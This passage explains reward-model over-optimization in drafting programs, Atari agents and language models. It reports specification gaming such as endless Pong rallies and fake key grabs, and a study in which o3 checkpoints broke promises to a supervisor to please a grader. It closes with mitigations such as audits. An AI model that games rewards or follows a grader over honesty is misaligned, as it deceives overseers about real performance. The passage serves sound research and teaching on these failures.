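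Segan and colleagues trained four offline methods on the drafts. CQL and IQL, which never scores unrecorded actions, both stay close to human choices. MCQ is gentler. As *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, it gives possibly unrecorded actions a substitute target value instead of simply pushing them down. The fourth method penalizes only scores above a threshold. Judged strength in the table is the average chance of winning against eight shared opponents, according to models trained on other games and corrected for a bias towards rare teams:

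| Drafter | Rare teams | Judged strength | True strength compared with the ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 63% | 58.3% | 0 |
| Ordinary policy, rare trios forbidden | 0.8% | 56.1% | −2.6 |
| Trained and played with rare trios forbidden | 0.3% | 56.6% | 0.0 |
| CQL | 14% | 43.8% | −19.4 |
| IQL | 23% | 43.3% | −18.6 |
| MCQ | 92% | 45.0% | – |
| Penalty above a threshold | 66% | 48.5% | −12.8 |

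CQL and IQL mostly reproduced teams that people had already played, and in a separate tournament CQL was barely stronger than plain imitation. MCQ strayed further from the data than search did, and 28% of its teams included a trio of heroes that had never appeared together in the data. None of the four was nearly as strong as search.

Caution may not be the main reason for the gap. The offline methods had to learn the value of each pick from the result of a whole match. Without a penalty, the same kind of network scored a pick from a won game above one from a lost game only 52.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These methods also drafted without search or the rule on roles. The comparison therefore shows that these methods draft poorly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties.

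Segan and colleagues also tried a penalty within the search. They scored each finished draft with 20 networks and subtracted one or two standard deviations of the scores from their average. The search still chose rare teams 71% to 72% of the time, the same as without the penalty, and became no stronger. The networks probably disagreed too little about these teams for the penalty to matter.

### A leak that search exploits

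The network's accuracy on rare teams depended on how Segan and colleagues computed its statistics. Suppose a pair of heroes appears in five training games and wins two of the first four. Its win rate over all five is 3/5 if it won the fifth game and 2/5 if it lost. A network that receives this win rate as an input for the fifth game can partly infer the result from it. The network then learns to rely far too much on such statistics, especially for rare combinations, where one game changes the rate most.

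Segan and colleagues avoided this by dividing the games into five parts and computing the statistics for each game from the other four parts. To see what the leak would have done, they also trained networks with it. They then gave the search more visits per move in training and compared the network's own score for the resulting drafts with the score from independent judges:

| Visits per move in training | Own score, with leak | Judges, with leak | Own score, no leak | Judges, no leak |
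|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 74.2% | 65.6% | 72.3% | 66.5% |
| 400 | 78.5% | 65.3% | 74.0% | 66.2% |
| 800 | 81.1% | 63.6% | 75.1% | 66.5% |

With the leak, more search in training raised the program's own score by 6.9 points while the judges' score fell by 2.0, a pattern that researchers also find when they optimize a system against a learned reward model. The share of teams with a serious gap, such as no healer, rose from 11% to 27%. Without the leak, more search raised the program's own score by 2.8 points, but the judges' score did not measurably change.

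The program's makers could easily have missed the leak. In a separate experiment, a leaky network appeared to be 59.7% accurate on its own validation games, but was 56.2% accurate on games that were not used to compute its statistics. Comparing several networks did not reveal the leak, because four that shared the same leaky statistics agreed almost perfectly.

### Judges, experts and the players themselves

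The judges are also models trained on human games, so they may share some of the program's errors. On real games, they overrated the rarest 1% of teams by about 4 points. Even after Segan and colleagues corrected for this, the judges ranked the unrestricted policy above the restricted one with search. In the simulated worlds, the ranking was reversed.

They had hoped expert players could provide an independent check. Nine Master-rank players compared pairs of drafts and picked the one they thought would win. On pairs drafted by programs, they agreed with the models in 244 of 488 judgments, no better than chance. When a search program's draft faced one from a program that stayed close to human play, they chose the human-like draft in 152 of 215 cases. This is weak evidence against the search, because the experts were poor at predicting the winners of real games. They picked the winner 60%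 of the time in games at the lowest skill level and did no better than chance at higher levels.

The network also ignores who is playing. In a follow-up, *Drafting for the Players*, Segan, Pysher and Lipson (2026) found that adding each player's record with each hero raised accuracy from 57.2% to 62.7% on 84,658 new games. When experienced players try a hero for the first time, their results fall about 7 points short of what the heroes alone would predict. People mostly pick heroes they know, so the recorded win rates partly reflect their familiarity. A search based only on heroes loses the benefit of this familiarity. It gave 18.5% of players a hero they had never played, compared with 2.3% in the human drafts under the same rule for matching players to heroes.

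To check drafts against real results, Segan and colleagues looked up how each player later performed on the heroes a program had assigned them. Judges given only the heroes estimated that the hero-only search had a 63.4% chance of beating the players' own drafts. But by the players' later results, its choices were 1.6 points worse than their own, though the interval includes zero. Adding player information to the value network was not enough, because the search still considered mostly heroes that were popular in general. In the final version, the policy that suggests heroes also used player information, and the resulting drafts did 2.8 points better than the players' own. This version also avoided rare trios, with no detectable loss in performance.

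These later results come only from players who happened to use the relevant heroes again, in games where the players chose the heroes themselves. They don't measure how often a team would win if it followed the program's advice. A trial is under way to record games in which teams do follow it.

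## Atari agents trained against a learned reward model

The hero-drafting network learned from the results of matches, but many tasks have no win or loss to learn from. Nobody has a formula for a good backflip, for example, though people recognise one when they see it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017) taught a simulated robot to do backflips using 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour to collect. They used these judgements to train a reward model, a network that scores behaviour. The robot then learned by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and coming to favour those that earned a high score.

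### From comparisons to a score

Christiano and colleagues also tested the method on seven Atari video games, where they could check the learned score against the real one. They blacked out the score on the screen so that the agent could not read it. People watched pairs of clips of the agent's play, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip or called it a tie. The reward model turns its scores into a prediction of that choice:

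$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

R₁ and R₂ are the totals of the model's moment-by-moment scores for the first and second clips. If the totals are 2 and 1, the model predicts that a person will choose the first clip 73% of the time. Totals of 12 and 11 give the same prediction because only the difference matters, as with chess ratings. The training penalty is −ln p, as for KataGo's value network, but here p is the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice.

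Self-play can correct many of a value network's errors because the rules of the game decide who won. A reward model, however, defines what counts as winning. If it rewards hitting the ball instead of winning the rally, an agent can get a high score by hitting the ball forever, and further play won't reveal the error. Only more human judgements can correct it. This is close to Wiener's worry about a machine that wins only on points.

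### Endless rallies in Pong

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth and score when the other misses. Christiano and colleagues trained some agents with comparisons collected only at the start. Some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. In this test a program made the comparisons from the true score, so human error was not the cause.

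Their explanation is that the agent's play changes during training, so the early clips taught the reward model only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong misses often and seldom wins a point, so those clips probably showed many things to avoid and few to aim for. An endless rally avoids misses but leaves the score level. A table in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) shows that the same kind of agent won by about 20 points out of a possible 21 when it was trained with comparisons collected throughout training.

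### Frozen reward models

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games. The agents first imitated an expert's recorded play, then trained for 50 million steps while the reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. Most of these comparisons again came from a program with access to the true score.

They then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. A finished reward model ought to make learning easier, but in no game did the new agent do significantly better than agents whose reward model had kept learning. In three games it did much worse. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such failures, describes what the agents did:

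| Game | Score when the reward model kept learning | Behaviour that the frozen model rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Hero | 35,000 | Shots that just miss a spider |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | Moves that seem about to take a key, but don't |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | Moves that seem about to catch a suspect, but don't |

Ibarz and colleagues plotted one run for each of these games. The learned score climbed during training while the true score collapsed.

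They attribute this to imprecisely timed rewards. A comparison shows which clip was better, but not which moment in its 1.7 seconds made it better. A model that rewards the agent just before it takes the key will therefore predict the comparisons almost as well as one that rewards it at the right moment. If the model gives 1 point for each approach, an agent that takes the key gets only 1 point, because the key is then gone, while an agent that steps forward and back ten times without taking it gets 10.

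While the reward model was still being trained, clips of the agent exploiting it lost their comparisons, so the model stopped rewarding that behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen models, though some of the other runs had periods when the learned score rose while the true score fell. New agents could still exploit the frozen models even though each model had already been used to train one successful agent.

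When people made the comparisons, some errors came from their judgements. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit on the restart.

### How the true score rises and then falls

An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) is small enough to show how more optimization can first help and then hurt. A language model answers a question in one of three ways:

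| Answer | How often | True quality | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The learned score looks sound in ordinary use because it ranks the two common answers correctly. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score. The average true quality of the kept answer is 0.74 with one answer, 0.84 with four, 0.81 with ten and 0.47 with a hundred. A set of a hundred answers has an 87% chance of including the bad one, which is always selected when present because it has the highest learned score.

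Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of about 90,000 pairs of answers, then optimized language models against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

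They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which says how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave originally. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL, these curves fitted the gold score R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The second curve is for reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here only for illustration, the first curve gives:

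| Answers to choose from | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n when they had data only up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike those the reward model trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random errors in the reward model cannot explain the fall, because their effect, known as the winner's curse, makes progress slower than it looks but never reverses it. If the true score and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally spread out, half of any gain in the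 learned score is real. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score held up for longer.

One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one a small reward model scored highest was "A sponge", with 0.23 from that model and 0.48 from the gold model. The highest-scoring of 1,000 was a sentence about tornadoes, with 0.90 from the small model and −0.34 from the gold model. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was about potholes, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge. The gold model is evidently an imperfect substitute for a person, and the curves don't capture its errors.

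### Measurements since then

The Atari experiments and Gao's curves used far weaker models than today's, but the basic pattern has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so even perfect use of them can do no better than pick the best of those. If the answers' true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain Δ obeys

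$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

K is the limit on the KL divergence, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. If p is 1 and K is large, the maximum gain is 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the maximum by only 37%. Raising K beyond the logarithm brings no benefit and risks over-optimization.

In their experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best achievable score grew in line with √(log M), which fitted much better than M or √M. With the smallest reward models, however, they could not distinguish this from growth in proportion to log M.

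Problems can also appear while the true score is rising. *CriticHack* (2026) trained simulated robots on learned visual rewards and found that their success rate rose while one kind of failure became more common, so tracking only the success rate would not have revealed the problem.

### Models that side with their grader

An Atari agent can exploit a reward model without knowing it exists, whereas a language model may know that a program called a grader scores its answers during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards.

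They used versions saved early and late in a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the two preferences are swapped. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work. They recorded how often it broke the promise:

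| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

One party wants honesty in both sets of documents, so the difference shows whose wishes the model follows. The late version mostly followed the grader's. Later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial matters such as quotation mark style, averaged over 14 coding tests. When the conflict in the documents was between users and the leadership, with no grader involved, behaviour changed little over the run. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

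These results come mainly from coding tasks, and the o3 versions were not those OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some other difference between the documents favoured the grader. But that would not easily explain the rise during training, because early and late versions read the same kind of documents. Gao and colleagues had warned in 2022 that their curves might no longer hold once models could manipulate a reward model on purpose. Højmark and colleagues did not measure such curves, but a model that chooses its actions by what it thinks the grader rewards is a step closer to deliberate manipulation.

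### The case against searching for the highest score

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* against building agents that search for the plan a grader rates highest. Such an agent has a reason to find plans that the grader overrates, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten choices at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 plans. If the grader badly overrates only one in a trillion, the search could still find 100 million such plans. Turner doubts that anyone can make a grader robust enough to withstand such a search.

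Turner does not object to planning itself. In Turner's example, the designers want an agent that makes diamonds. If the agent instead wants a high rating for its diamond plans, it gains from fooling the grader. An agent that wants diamonds would try to avoid plans that exploit mistakes in its own judgement, because it gains nothing from fooling itself.

Critics reply that someone still has to give the agent the right values, and that training with a flawed reward can fail to do so. For example, training might produce an agent that values both diamonds and worthless lookalikes. Such an agent would not fool itself, but it might fill the world with lookalikes, which would be no better for its makers.

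The evidence from games supports Turner's description of the danger more than the conclusion that the design is hopeless. Search over a learned score made AlphaZero superhuman and outperformed the cautious methods in hero drafting, even though it often picked rare teams. Gao's curves also rise before they fall. But the value networks in those games learned from real results, and a draft offers far fewer options than an open-ended plan. Turner's argument is strongest where the search is very powerful and nothing outside the grader checks the outcome.

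### Updating, limiting and checking the score

Ibarz and colleagues kept training the reward model while the agent trained. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of doing this by assuming that α and β stay the same after each update and that the distances add. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, training to a distance of d = 4 against one reward model gives a true score of 4 × (1 − 0.5 ln 4), or 1.23. Four rounds of training to d = 1, each against a new reward model, give a true score of 1 each, or 4 in total.

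The gains are smaller in practice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimization but helps less each time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to favour apologies. It proposes updating the reward model continuously, using the internal states of the language model being trained.

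Updating the reward model also fails when people misjudge what they see. In another experiment from 2017, a simulated robot hand learned to move between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced this behavior. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton have proposed letting a reward function adapt to users' reported satisfaction, which faces the same difficulty. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that their plan will not work.

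*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR AI, also suggests controlling how hard a system optimizes. It notes that a system is more likely to exploit a model whose score it trains on directly. The usual method of control subtracts a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the initial policy. In Gao's experiments, this worked like stopping training early and did not improve the true score at any given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings. Developers also need some measure of the true score, which they lacked to begin with, to know when to stop.

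People can judge what the search finds, much as KataGo's developers added positions from successful attacks to its training. Random sampling may be slow to find an exploit. Ibarz and colleagues collected about 13 pairs of clips on average in each round of 100,000 steps, so a trick that took up 1% of play would appear in the sample about once every four rounds. KataGo's history also suggests that fixing known exploits does not prevent new ones. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tested surprise audits, which check some answers against the gold score during training. The audits can vary in how often they occur, how large the penalties are, and which answers they target. Frequent audits reduced the reward that models earned without improving their true score.
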